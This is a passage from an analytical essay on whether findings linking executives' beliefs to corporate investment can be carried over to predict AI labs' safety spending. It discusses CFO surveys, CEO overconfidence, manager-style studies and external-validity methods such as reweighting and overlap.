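# Can research on executives' beliefs predict how much AI labs devote to safety?

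## What is being carried over from public firms to AI labs?

AI labs are the handful of companies, or divisions of larger companies, that build the most capable general AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Every lab has to decide how much of its staff, computing power and money to put into making models more capable and how much into keeping them from doing harm, but outsiders can see very little of that decision.

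The heads of several AI labs have said publicly that AI might end very badly for humanity. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Economists who study large samples of companies, most of them publicly listed, have found a relation between what top executives believe and what their firms invest in. Using a leader's beliefs to predict a lab's safety effort assumes that this relation also holds at AI labs.

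### The inference

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In large samples of companies, leaders' beliefs shift what their firms invest in.
2. The leaders of AI labs differ in how likely they think a catastrophe is.
3. So those beliefs predict how large a share of its resources each lab gives to safety.

Premise 1 comes from corporate finance. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2015), in *Expectations and Investment*, used a survey of chief financial officers and found that their expectations of earnings growth explain planned and actual investment well. Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, inferred overconfidence from chief executives' personal portfolios and linked it to how closely a firm's investment follows its cash flow. Whether surveyed expectations predict behaviour is an empirical question, for AI labs as well as public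 firms. Shleifer makes the general point in a presentation, because economists did not always think such work worth doing, and he quotes Edward Prescott's 1977 remark that expectations, like utility, "are not observed".

At best, studies like these yield an average effect, which is how much an outcome changes, averaged over many firms, when the cause changes. Reaching the conclusion also requires a transfer, which means using a finding from one set of firms to draw conclusions about another. Here, both the kind of firm and the kind of belief change. A finance chief who expects higher earnings has an obvious reason to invest in earning them. A lab leader who expects catastrophe might fund safety work, slow down, leave the business, or continue in the hope of building advanced AI before someone worse does. Dario Amodei, who runs the lab Anthropic, gives a reason of that last kind in *We Must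 Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argues that staying out would either deny people the benefits of AI or leave it to authoritarian powers. Both premises could therefore be true even if the belief changed a lab's spending in an unexpected direction.

### The labs and their leaders

The main labs, with what their leaders have said about catastrophe, are these:

- Anthropic, under Dario Amodei. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".
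- OpenAI, under Sam Altman. Asked about a 10% chance of extinction, Altman did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but called a risk of that size unacceptable, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).
- Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, who wants governments to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. It is part of Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" but expects humanity to rally against it, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) recounts.
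- Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, who in 2024 put deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks".
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, under Elon Musk, whose stated odds of doom have hovered between 10% and 20%, by the account of Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, under Liang Wenfeng, who rarely speaks in public at all.
- Z.ai, also Chinese, under Peng Zhang, who in October 2025 signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

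The remarks by Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Liang and Zhang come from a lab-by-lab compilation by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

The leaders do differ, but more coarsely than the percentages suggest. Amodei's stated range, 10% to 25% according to Shontell, includes all of Musk's. Altman gives no number. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so signing it doesn't distinguish their labs. The widest visible gap is between those three and Zuckerberg. A careful reader could sort the leaders into two or three groups, with Liang left out, but would struggle to place them along a scale.

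### What counts as a belief

An executive belief is what a top leader expects to happen. Personality, preferences and incentives can produce the same behaviour as a belief, so a study that doesn't separate them from beliefs will overstate the effect of beliefs.

Personality is the hardest factor to separate out, even in the company studies. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their personal exposure to their own company's risk. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared the stock-option version of this measure with detailed personality assessments and found that it was associated with several specific characteristics and with lower general ability. A bold temperament, rather than any particular forecast, might explain both the unexercised options and the investment.

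A preference is what a leader wants. Two people could agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to hurry, because one of them cares more about the diseases that AI might cure. Amodei writes that he feels this urgency personally, having lost his father to an illness that became curable a few years later. He also puts the odds of disaster at one in four, but that estimate alone doesn't reflect how much he values curing diseases sooner.

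Incentives are what the surroundings reward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that leaders who fear catastrophe and race anyway are caught in a collective action problem, because each may prefer that everyone slow down but lose by slowing down alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that competition and the drive to survive together lead firms to take less than the efficient level of care against rare, enormous losses. If these arguments are right, a lab's leaders can sincerely hold a belief for years with little effect on what the lab does.

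Researchers can infer a leader's beliefs from what the leader says (stated beliefs) or from choices in which the leader has something to lose (revealed beliefs). Malmendier preferred revealed beliefs. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, she explains that what a chief executive does with his own money is the telling indicator, whereas boasts to the media "could all be show". Almost everything in the list of leaders above is a stated belief.

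### What counts as safety allocation

Safety allocation is the staff, compute, money and delay that a lab devotes to reducing harm from its models. Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run them. Delay counts even if the lab hires nobody, because holding back a finished model for two months of further testing means losing sales and ground to competitors. These forms overlap, since money buys both staff and processors, so adding them into one total would count some of the effort twice.

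A safety share is the safety allocation divided by the lab's total of the same resource. For delay, the natural total is the time from the start of a model's development to its release. A hypothetical lab with 200 safety staff out of 2,000 has a safety share of 10%. If it grows to 4,000 people, with 300 working on safety, its allocation rises by half but its share falls to 7.5%. The share is the better measure of priority, so the conclusion of the inference refers to the share.

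A lab can hire more safety researchers in the same year that it drops a promise to pause development, and someone who counts only researchers will miss the second change. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but argued that this was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the pace at which they improve their models. Two months earlier, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

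People also disagree about which harms AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a common usage, the "Catastrophic Conception", on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. A broader usage also includes ordinary harms, such as biased decisions. The definition can affect survey answers. In a survey of machine learning experts cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 70% wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the examples of such research included unfair or biased AI, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". This disagreement makes it harder to predict safety spending from leaders' beliefs. Fear of extinction gives a leader a reason to spend on preventing it, but no obvious reason to spend on a filter for offensive language, and a lab may enter both in the same budget line.

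### Explaining, ranking and forecasting

People who say that leaders' beliefs "predict" safety effort may mean different things. The weakest claim is that, on average, labs whose leaders take catastrophe seriously give more to safety. A stronger claim is that one can tell from leaders' beliefs which of two named labs gives the higher share to safety. The strongest is that one can forecast a single lab's next decision, such as whether OpenAI will hold back its next model.

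A made-up example shows how a real tendency across labs can still predict little about a single lab. Suppose that labs with worried leaders give 11% of their staff to safety on average, and labs with unworried leaders 9%. Suppose also that other factors spread the labs' shares around those averages in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If one picks a lab from each group at random, the difference between them has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of about 7 (5 times the square root of 2). The lab with the worried leader therefore has the larger share only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if leaders' worry made no difference. For a single lab with a worried leader, the best guess is 11%, and the range that covers 95% of cases runs from about 1% to 21%.

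To support the claim about averages, a researcher needs many firms and some assurance that labs respond as those firms do. To rank labs, the researcher also needs beliefs measured on a common scale and an effect that is large compared with all the other differences between labs. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index ranked Anthropic first with a C+, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A ranking based on what Musk and Zuckerberg say about catastrophe would have put xAI above Meta.

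That is only a weak warning, because the grades do not measure the share of resources that labs devote to safety. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts read public documents and companies' survey answers, and the institute averages their assessments without auditing anyone. One of the index's indicators also drew on the institute's 2025 compilation of leaders' remarks, so a researcher who tested stated beliefs against such an index would partly be comparing leaders' remarks with those same remarks.

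A forecast of one lab's next step depends on particulars such as who can overrule the leader, what rivals are about to release, and what the latest tests found. Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development. An average over hundreds of companies cannot show whether he would. The lab's own history would be more useful, especially whether the resources it devoted to safety changed when its leader's views did. Altman's public views have changed considerably. The Future of Life Institute's compilation of them ranges from a 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" to a 2025 essay in which he expected the transition to feel "impressive but manageable".

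### Why try the transfer at all

The case for applying this research to AI labs is stronger than these difficulties suggest. At some labs, very few people make the decisions, and one of them may be able to commit the whole company. In a September 2026 essay, for example, Amodei described what he had personally "become convinced" of and, a few paragraphs later, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Lab leaders also volunteer their views on the relevant danger, whereas Gennaioli and colleagues had to rely on a survey to learn what finance chiefs expected.

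There is little other evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that transparency about the largest models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey for the first time in its December 2025 edition. Amodei gives no figure for his "substantial fraction". A regulator who wants a rough idea of a lab's priorities this year may therefore have to infer them from its leader's beliefs, but the same shortage of data makes that inference hard to check.

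One reason to doubt that findings from public firms apply to AI labs is that the labs' leaders may not have the same managerial discretion, meaning the freedom to act on personal views. That discretion depends on who owns the company and who can dismiss the leader. Hassabis answers to Google, so he may have less of it than a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

The two kinds of belief also differ in whether they can be tested. Researchers can check a finance chief's earnings forecast against actual earnings within a year or so, but they can't score a probability of extinction that way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put that probability at 10% to 20%, yet he calls such numbers "a wild guess" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

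Safety work may also be too mixed with product work to measure separately. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell, so a lab would do much of this work even if its leader weren't worried about AI's dangers.

There are also far fewer AI labs to study. Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large companies over fifteen years, whereas the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies.

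## How well do executives' beliefs predict investment in the firms studied?

When finance chiefs expect profits to grow faster, their firms usually invest more. This relation is strong for American business as a whole but weak for any single company. Researchers also disagree about how much of a firm's behaviour comes from the person in charge, which matters for AI labs because the argument about them starts from individual leaders.

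### Asking finance chiefs

Gennaioli and colleagues came closest to measuring a belief directly. They used a quarterly survey, run from Duke University, that asks finance chiefs by what percentage they expect their company's earnings, capital spending and other items to change over the next twelve months. Some respondents identify themselves, so their forecasts can be matched with their firms' accounts. The matched sample has about 850 usable answers from some 190 companies between 2005 and 2012. It leaves out firms that had lost money in the previous year, because a growth rate calculated from a loss means little.

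The main analysis compares each firm with itself over time. When a finance chief's forecast of earnings growth was one percentage point higher, the firm's planned investment growth was about 0.4 points higher, and its actual investment growth over the following year was about 0.6 points higher. Forecasts had a standard deviation of 19 points, and a difference of that size corresponds to about 11 points of actual investment growth. But actual investment growth had a standard deviation of 53 points, so most of its variation came from other factors.

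The 0.6 may reflect news about the firm rather than the effect of the finance chief's outlook. Suppose a large customer has just signed a long contract. The finance chief expects higher earnings and the firm builds a new plant, but a gloomier finance chief would have seen the same contract and probably built the same plant. In that case, the forecast predicts investment because both follow from the contract, and it is weak evidence about the forecaster.

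Shared news of this kind does seem to explain some of the relation. Earnings forecasts by stock analysts, who work outside the firm, also predict the firm's investment plans, with a coefficient about half as large. Gennaioli and colleagues say they did not try to isolate the part of expectations that observable facts cannot explain. They tested whether expectations as a whole go with investment, which does not show how investment would change if a firm replaced its finance chief with a more pessimistic one.

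However, the forecasts reflected mistakes as well as accurate inside knowledge. Finance chiefs expected too much after very profitable years and too little after poor ones. When past profitability was one standard deviation higher, their forecasts overshot by a further 0.6 standard deviations. This pattern doesn't prove that the mistakes themselves affect investment.

Causation could also run backwards, if a firm that has already decided to invest expects the new equipment to raise its earnings. This is unlikely to explain much, because a year's capital spending averaged 4% of assets in the sample, so raising it by a tenth would add only 0.4% to a firm's assets, and new plant takes time to produce anything. Higher investment also went with finance chiefs' optimism about the whole US economy, which one company's investment plans would be unlikely to cause.

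### Reading beliefs from stock options

Researchers can infer executives' beliefs from what they do with their stock options instead of relying on what they say. An option gives its owner the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. Chief executives cannot sell these options or bet against their own company's shares, and their careers depend on the same company. A cautious chief executive would therefore exercise some options once they were well in profit and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate inferred that those who kept their options expected the shares to keep rising under their leadership.

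They used three versions of this idea:

- Holder 67 covers chief executives who, at least twice, had not exercised any of an option package by its fifth year although the share price stood more than 67% above the option's fixed price. Of the 113 who had the chance to do this, 58 qualified.
- Longholder covers those who ever kept an option until the last year of its life, which was usually ten years. Only 85 of 661 qualified.
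- Net Buyer covers those who bought company shares, on balance, in more years than they sold during their first five years in the data. Here 97 of 158 qualified.

The share of chief executives who count as overconfident ranges from 13% to 61%, depending on the version of the measure and which executives are eligible. The correlation between Holder 67 and Longholder was only 0.25, and Net Buyer had almost no correlation with either. Malmendier and Tate took these figures as a sign that all three versions capture the same thing. A sceptic could fairly answer that they capture a very noisy trait, or several different ones.

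A simple model links overconfidence to investment. With the interest rate set to zero, a rational chief executive keeps investing until the last dollar brings back one dollar. An overconfident chief executive overestimates every return by some fraction Δ, and so wants to keep investing until the last dollar brings back only 1/(1 + Δ) dollars, or 80 cents if Δ is 25%. Overconfident executives also think the stock market undervalues their company, so they see issuing new shares as selling them too cheaply. In the model, they therefore invest heavily when the firm has cash or can borrow safely, but hold back when it would have to issue shares.

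The data fit this prediction. For each extra dollar of cash flow, firms with Holder 67 chief executives invested about 23 cents more than other firms, or 17 cents more after allowing for differences between industries. When Malmendier and Tate split the firms into fifths by how much they depended on issuing shares and used the Longholder measure, only the most dependent fifth showed a significant effect, of about 50 cents.

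This finding is about how investment responds to cash, not how much confident chief executives invest. The Holder 67 estimates imply that confident chief executives invested less than their peers when annual cash flow was below roughly 21% of the firm's capital, and more when it was above that level.

Executives might hold on to an option for reasons other than belief. Kaplan and colleagues mention deferring tax, tolerating risk, having hedged the exposure elsewhere, being barred by the board from exercising, and knowing that the shares are undervalued. Malmendier and Tate had already addressed the last of these. Executives with inside knowledge should have profited from waiting, but those who exercised late beat the S&P 500 only about 46% of the time. The investment result was also almost unchanged for chief executives who had lost money on at least one option by waiting. Risk tolerance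 is harder to rule out. Malmendier and Tate argued that it should make a firm more willing to borrow, and so less dependent on its own cash, but that argument depends on their model of how firms raise money.

Low ability is another possible explanation. Kaplan and colleagues used four-hour interviews with more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs, 67 of whom went on to run public companies. Less able chief executives also tied investment more closely to cash flow, perhaps because they treated the cash on hand as a budget. The Longholder measure still predicted the pattern after the researchers controlled for ability, which supports the original interpretation, but this evidence is weak because only nine of the 67 were Longholders.

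### Following managers between firms

Another way to separate a manager's influence from the company's is to follow managers who change jobs. If a manager's old firm invested unusually heavily, and the new firm starts to do so after the manager arrives, the manager may be the reason. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 top managers who had worked for at least two of about 600 large US firms between 1969 and 1999. Of these managers, 117 moved from one chief executive job to another.

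They first modelled each firm's capital spending using its cash flow, market valuation and size, the year, and a constant for each firm, which explained 91% of the variation. Adding a constant for each chief executive raised that figure by 3 percentage points, and adding constants for finance chiefs and other senior managers brought the total gain to just over 5 points. The total gain was also 5 points for research and development spending, and about 11 points for the number of acquisitions.

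The estimated differences between managers were large, although those gains look small beside 91%. Moving from a manager a quarter of the way up the ranking to one three quarters of the way up raised yearly investment by an amount equal to 20% of the firm's fixed assets. The average firm invested about 30% a year.

Bertrand and Schoar measure what they call executives' "style", not their beliefs, and leave open whether it comes from preferences, skills or opinions. Even if all their numbers are right, beliefs could explain only part of the effect.

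The numbers may not be right. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate the study and generally got weaker results. They then repeated the analysis with managers assigned at random to firms where they had never worked, and these assignments seemed to explain company policy about as well as the real ones did. One likely reason is that a firm's investment often stays high or low for several years, so a constant fitted to a manager's years at the firm will seem to explain the investment even if the manager had no effect on it.

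Bertrand and Schoar found that a manager's unusual policies in one firm predicted unusual policies in the next. One extra point of debt in the first job went with about half a point in the second. When they pretended that each manager had arrived three years early, the relation nearly disappeared, which suggests that policy changed on or after the real arrival. These results are better evidence than the gain in explained variation, but they still don't show who wanted the change.

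### Boards choose their leaders

Suppose a board decides that its company should expand, hires a chief executive known for expanding companies, and the company expands. An outside researcher sees an optimistic chief executive and a rise in investment, but both followed from the board's decision. If the first candidate had turned the job down, the board would have hired another optimist.

Bertrand and Schoar accept this possibility. They point out that firms do not hire top executives at random, so they do not claim to estimate what managers cause. Their timing check cannot rule out this possibility, because a board may already have a plan and wait for the new chief executive before acting on it.

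Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, examined what happened when chief executives left for reasons unconnected with company policy, such as sudden death. In these cases, the board had not timed the change to suit a new plan. If leaders imposed their own views, policy should still change more than usual afterwards, since the successor's views would differ from the predecessor's. Fee and colleagues found no unusually large changes after such departures. They did find large changes when the departure was related to the firm's own circumstances, and even larger ones where the board probably had more candidates to choose from.

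*Managers with and without Style* concludes that leaders may well have an effect, but that boards anticipate this effect when they appoint them. It also reports that managers do not seem to carry their styles from one employer to the next, which directly contradicts Bertrand and Schoar. It further reports that the usual statistical test for such styles is unsuitable.

There is a way to defend the influence of leaders against this evidence. After a sudden death, a board that was content with its course would look for a successor who thought like the predecessor. Policy would then stay steady even if the leader's beliefs had real force. The finding therefore counts against leaders who act on views their boards don't share, more than it counts against beliefs as such. In either case the board has a large say in which beliefs reach the top job. (A founder whom no board appointed is another matter.)

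Selection can also put people with unusual beliefs in the top jobs even when no board wants those beliefs. In their review *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, Guenzel and Malmendier (2020) describe a model by Goel and Thakor in which managers compete for promotion on their results. Overconfident managers underrate risk and so take on riskier projects. Some do very badly, but one of them is also likely to have the best record in the group, so a board that promotes the manager with the best record will tend to promote an overconfident one. In another model they discuss, boards deliberately choose moderately overconfident leaders, because overconfidence offsets a cautious manager's reluctance to take worthwhile risks.

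According to the same review, overconfident chief executives are about seven times as likely as others to appoint overconfident finance chiefs. A finance chief's survey answer may therefore partly reflect the chief executive's outlook.

To get around selection, researchers have studied influences on executives that date from long before their appointment and that boards could not have caused. Malmendier and Tate found that investment followed cash flow more closely under chief executives born in the 1930s, which fits a lasting distrust of capital markets among people who grew up in the Depression. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who began their careers in a recession invest less in capital equipment and research, an earlier result that they build on in *Does the Market Value CEO Styles?* (2016). But boards still choose whom to hire from each generation, and Guenzel and Malmendier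 note that people who start work in a recession tend to end up running smaller firms, so selection by company size remains a problem.

Selection is a smaller problem for predicting investment than for showing what causes it. If boards that want growth reliably hire optimists, an optimistic chief executive is a useful sign of coming investment, even if the optimism itself has no effect on investment. A sitting leader's change of mind is a less dependable sign. If selection were the whole explanation, the change would not affect investment, because the board's plan would be the same as before.

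### How much of the "CEO effect" is luck?

Management researchers have long argued about a related quantity, the "CEO effect", which is the share of the differences in company performance attributable to who the chief executive is. Quigley and Graffin (2017) report in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* that past estimates were most often near 15%.

Chance alone can produce a figure of that size. If every firm's annual profit were a random draw and chief executives made no difference, one who served for five years would still look talented or incompetent depending on luck. Averaging over five years removes only four fifths of the random variation, so a simple calculation would credit chief executives with about 20% of the differences in performance, and with more if their terms were shorter.

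Fitza (2014) concluded in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that most of what researchers had credited to chief executives could be chance. He used results from the 1,500 largest US firms between 1993 and 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015).

Quigley and Graffin replied that his method overstated the role of chance. They used multilevel modelling, which is designed for data where yearly results are grouped by chief executive, and chief executives by firm. It allows for the unreliability of averages over a few years. They found a CEO effect of about 22% in real company data but only 0.1% in simulated data. If the method were merely picking up noise, it should have produced a sizeable effect in both.

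Fitza (2017), in *How Much Do CEOs Really Matter?*, restated his view that the effect is mostly chance. Quigley and Graffin seem to have the better argument about year-to-year noise, but it is less clear that they have dealt with luck that lasts. If the price of oil is high throughout one CEO's time at an oil company and low throughout the next CEO's, the resulting difference in performance can still appear as a CEO effect in a multilevel model.

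Both sides were arguing about performance, which depends on customers, rivals and the economy as well as on management. Executives decide how much to invest, so a leader could have a strong influence on what the firm spends and almost no influence on what it earns. Fitza's argument therefore does little to directly undermine the studies of investment. But the same statistical error is possible in those studies, because Jarosiewicz and Ross's test with random appointments shows that short terms in office can create apparent leader effects in spending too.

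Other senior managers' views may also matter, and a study that records only the chief executive's beliefs misses them. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other senior managers between 2004 and 2017, and found that the other managers had important effects on performance, though smaller than the chief executives'. In Bertrand and Schoar's data, much of the gain in explaining acquisitions came from managers other than the chief executive and finance chief, particularly heads of divisions and chief operating officers.

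### What holds among the original firms

The evidence is strongest for the direction of the relation. Higher expected earnings go with more investment, both planned and actual. This holds for individual firms and for the whole economy, even after accounting for many other variables. Kaplan and colleagues also found the link between overconfidence and cash flow in a separate sample.

With all their control variables included, Gennaioli and colleagues estimate that investment growth is 0.3 to 0.4 points higher for each additional point of expected earnings growth, somewhat less than in their simpler estimates. Nobody has established how much of this increase would remain if the belief changed but the firm's prospects, board and other managers stayed the same.

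Executives' beliefs leave most of the variation in individual firms' investment unexplained. The following shares come from Gennaioli and colleagues. The figures for US business as a whole also include a time trend, and those for individual firms measure variation around each firm's own average.

| Outcome | US business as a whole, forecast only | Single firms, forecast only | Single firms, forecast and all controls |
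|---|---|---|---|
| Planned investment growth | 62% | 9.5% | 13% |
| Actual investment growth | 38% | 4.3% | 27% |

The drop from the first column to the second probably occurs because events at individual companies, such as a factory fire or a cancelled project, largely cancel out in a national total, while a shift in mood that many finance chiefs share does not. For a single company, a fire may explain all of that year's change in investment. Finance chiefs' forecasts leave about 96% of the variation in single firms' actual investment growth unexplained, and adding all the controls still leaves 73% unexplained.

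Malmendier and Tate's results are similar in this respect. Cash flow and market valuation alone accounted for 13% of the variation in investment. The figure rose to 56% when they gave each firm and each year its own constant and let the effect of cash flow differ from year to year. Further controls raised it to 61%, and the measure of overconfidence raised it to 62%.

That last point understates what leaders might contribute, because a constant for each firm absorbs the effect of everything about the firm that stays the same, including a chief executive who never leaves. Few firms in Malmendier and Tate's sample had both a confident and a less confident leader at different times. Bertrand and Schoar could not estimate the effects of managers who spent their whole careers at one company. These methods are therefore least informative about leaders who have been in charge from the beginning.

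## When does a finding about one set of firms hold for another?

Founders still run many AI labs, and the company studies cover founders worse than any other leaders. Even if those studies are faultless, their findings may not hold for these labs. This is a question of external validity, which is how far a result extends beyond the cases that produced it.

### Four kinds of difference

Researchers who want to use a finding elsewhere can check whether the new cases are similar enough in four respects:

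- Units, meaning the people or organisations studied. The company samples consist mostly of large listed firms, whereas the AI labs include private companies and a division of Google.
- The cause. Finance chiefs forecast next year's earnings, while lab leaders guess at the odds of a disaster that has never happened.
- The outcome. Firms report capital spending in their accounts, but no accounting rule defines safety allocation, part of which is delay.
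- The setting. Most of the firms studied were American companies operating at some time between 1969 and 2012, whereas AI labs are racing one another to develop a technology that changes from month to month.

A difference in units is the easiest to handle, as long as the original sample includes some firms of each kind. If a tenth of the sampled firms have a controlling founder, for example, researchers can check whether beliefs matter more in those firms. If none do, the absence of founder control is part of the setting, and researchers cannot tell from the data what difference founder control makes.

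Two sets of firms also need to be less similar for the direction of an effect to carry over than for its size to. If beliefs shifted spending in the same direction in every kind of firm studied, and the effect at AI labs fell within the range of effects already seen, the direction would hold for the labs too. But the effect of fearing catastrophe could easily fall outside that range, because a frightened leader may decide to build AI faster.

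### Reweighting by type of firm

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. They then ask what the effect would be in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the Los Angeles age-group effects, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in each group.

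The same method works for firms:

Effect in the new population = Σ (effect within a type of firm × that type's share of the new population)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all the types. The numbers in the following example are invented. An effect of 0.1 means that investment growth rises by 0.1 percentage points for each extra percentage point of earnings growth the leader expects.

| Type of firm | Effect | Share of sample | Share of new population |
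|---|---|---|---|
| Widely held | 0.1 | 90% | 20% |
| Founder-controlled | 0.4 | 10% | 80% |
| Average effect | | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The average effect is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13 in the sample and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34 in the new population. Applying the sample average to the new population would understate the effect by more than half, even though the study was sound.

The new figure is also less certain than the old one, because 0.32 of the 0.34 comes from founder-controlled firms, which make up only a tenth of the sample.

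Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, gives two conditions that this kind of calculation must meet. The types must capture everything that both changes the effect and differs between the two populations, and every type in the new population must occur in the original sample.

### Do the types capture what matters?

In a variation on their example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the Los Angeles trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill will probably differ in age, and therefore in how they respond. Reweighting the Los Angeles results by skill would then give the wrong answer for New York.

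"Founder-controlled" could be just as poor a stand-in. Perhaps beliefs matter more in the sample's founder-controlled firms because those firms are small and the founder can look over every project. If so, a founder-controlled firm with thousands of employees would lack the feature that produced the 0.4.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula also fails if the cause changes a firm's type. For example, a founder who fears catastrophe might choose a legal form that shields safety work from investors. Sorting labs by legal form and averaging the effects would then omit the effect that the founder's belief had through the choice of legal form.

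Another difficulty is that the Los Angeles figures come from an experiment, whereas the correlation between executives' beliefs and investment partly reflects whom boards choose. *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) separates a cause's effect from this kind of selection in research on schooling, and allows both to vary from place to place. Among firms where no board chose the leader, the correlation could be different even if beliefs had the same effect on investment.

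Researchers rarely spell out such assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim think this is because stating an assumption invites criticism, so people prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They propose drawing a diagram of causes and effects that marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. A researcher who leaves a mechanism unmarked is claiming that it is the same in both, and critics can then challenge that claim directly.

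### When no sampled firm resembles an AI lab

A failure of the second condition, overlap, is harder to correct. Huang's main example is a programme in Northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults chosen at random from applicants who had passed a screening. The grants raised vocational training by 337 hours. When Huang reweighted the results to match the rest of the region on age, education and similar characteristics, the estimate fell to 207 hours and its standard error roughly quadrupled.

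Even that estimate uses no data on people who lacked the initiative to apply, and the region has many of them. Measuring initiative perfectly would not help, because everyone in the experiment had it.

The resulting error equals the share of the new population that has no counterpart in the sample, multiplied by the difference between the effect on that group and the effect on the rest. Suppose, in the invented example, that half the new population were unlike any sampled firm and that beliefs had no effect on that half. The true average would be 0.17, so the estimate of 0.34 would be too high by 0.17. A fairly small gap can overturn a result. Huang calculates that the estimate of the Ugandan programme's effect on earnings could drop to zero if the missing group were 18% of the population and accounted for 18% of the variation in the effect.

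With AI labs, the missing share may be 100%. Suppose that the effect of a leader's beliefs also depends on whether the firm's own product might kill a large part of humanity. The two types in the table then become four, and the sample contains only the two without that danger. If every lab belongs to the other two, the sum for the labs is 0.2 × (unknown) + 0.8 × (unknown). The 0.1 and the 0.4 are not part of this sum because they describe types that include no labs. Huang concludes more generally that if nobody in the new population resembles anyone in the sample, the sample cannot show how large the effect is in that population.

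Chemical and nuclear companies also risk killing many people, so a type defined more broadly, as firms whose leaders fear causing a disaster, could include some of them as well as AI labs. But grouping them this way assumes that fear of a local disaster, after which there are still courts to sue in and customers to lose, affects spending in the same way as fear of human extinction. The main company studies also did not measure fear of disaster of any size.

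More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) explains why for differences between settings. Suppose researchers have studied microloans to poor households in two countries. The loans are small and cheap in the first country, and larger and more expensive in the second, where their effect is 1.2 units higher. The researchers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from size and how much from price, so they cannot predict the effect of larger loans that are still cheap. Surveying more households in the same two countries would not help, but assuming a limit on how much each feature matters would. If neither size nor price can change the effect by more than 1 unit, then the larger size alone must add between 0.2 and 1 unit.

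This approach was tested on real lending experiments from seven countries by predicting one country's result from the other six. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, too few to estimate the model's nine terms for promotion, interest rates, loan size and their combinations without further assumptions. Under several assumptions, including that no combination of features mattered more than any single feature, the predicted effect on household revenue in Bosnia was between 37 and 127 units, and the actual estimate was 80. For Morocco, where the actual estimate was 81, the same assumptions gave a range from about −1,650 to 4,760.

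Lending conditions in Morocco were much further from those in any of the other six countries. Even the Bosnian result was fragile. Its range included zero once Boyarsky and colleagues allowed for sampling error, and dropping any one of the six countries left the direction of the effect unresolved. The company studies cover hundreds of firms, but for catastrophic risk they may amount to a single setting, which would allow no comparison.

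### Supporting factors, and the cost of refusing to transfer

In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), the philosopher Cartwright argues that a cause rarely produces its effect without supporting factors, just as a match won't light without oxygen. The average effect measured in one place depends on the mix of supporting factors there, so evidence that a policy worked in one place is far from enough to show that it will work in another.

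Her main case is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers how to feed their children better and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the programme. Save the Children reported that after six years malnutrition was as common in the areas covered as elsewhere, although caregivers in those areas knew more about nutrition.

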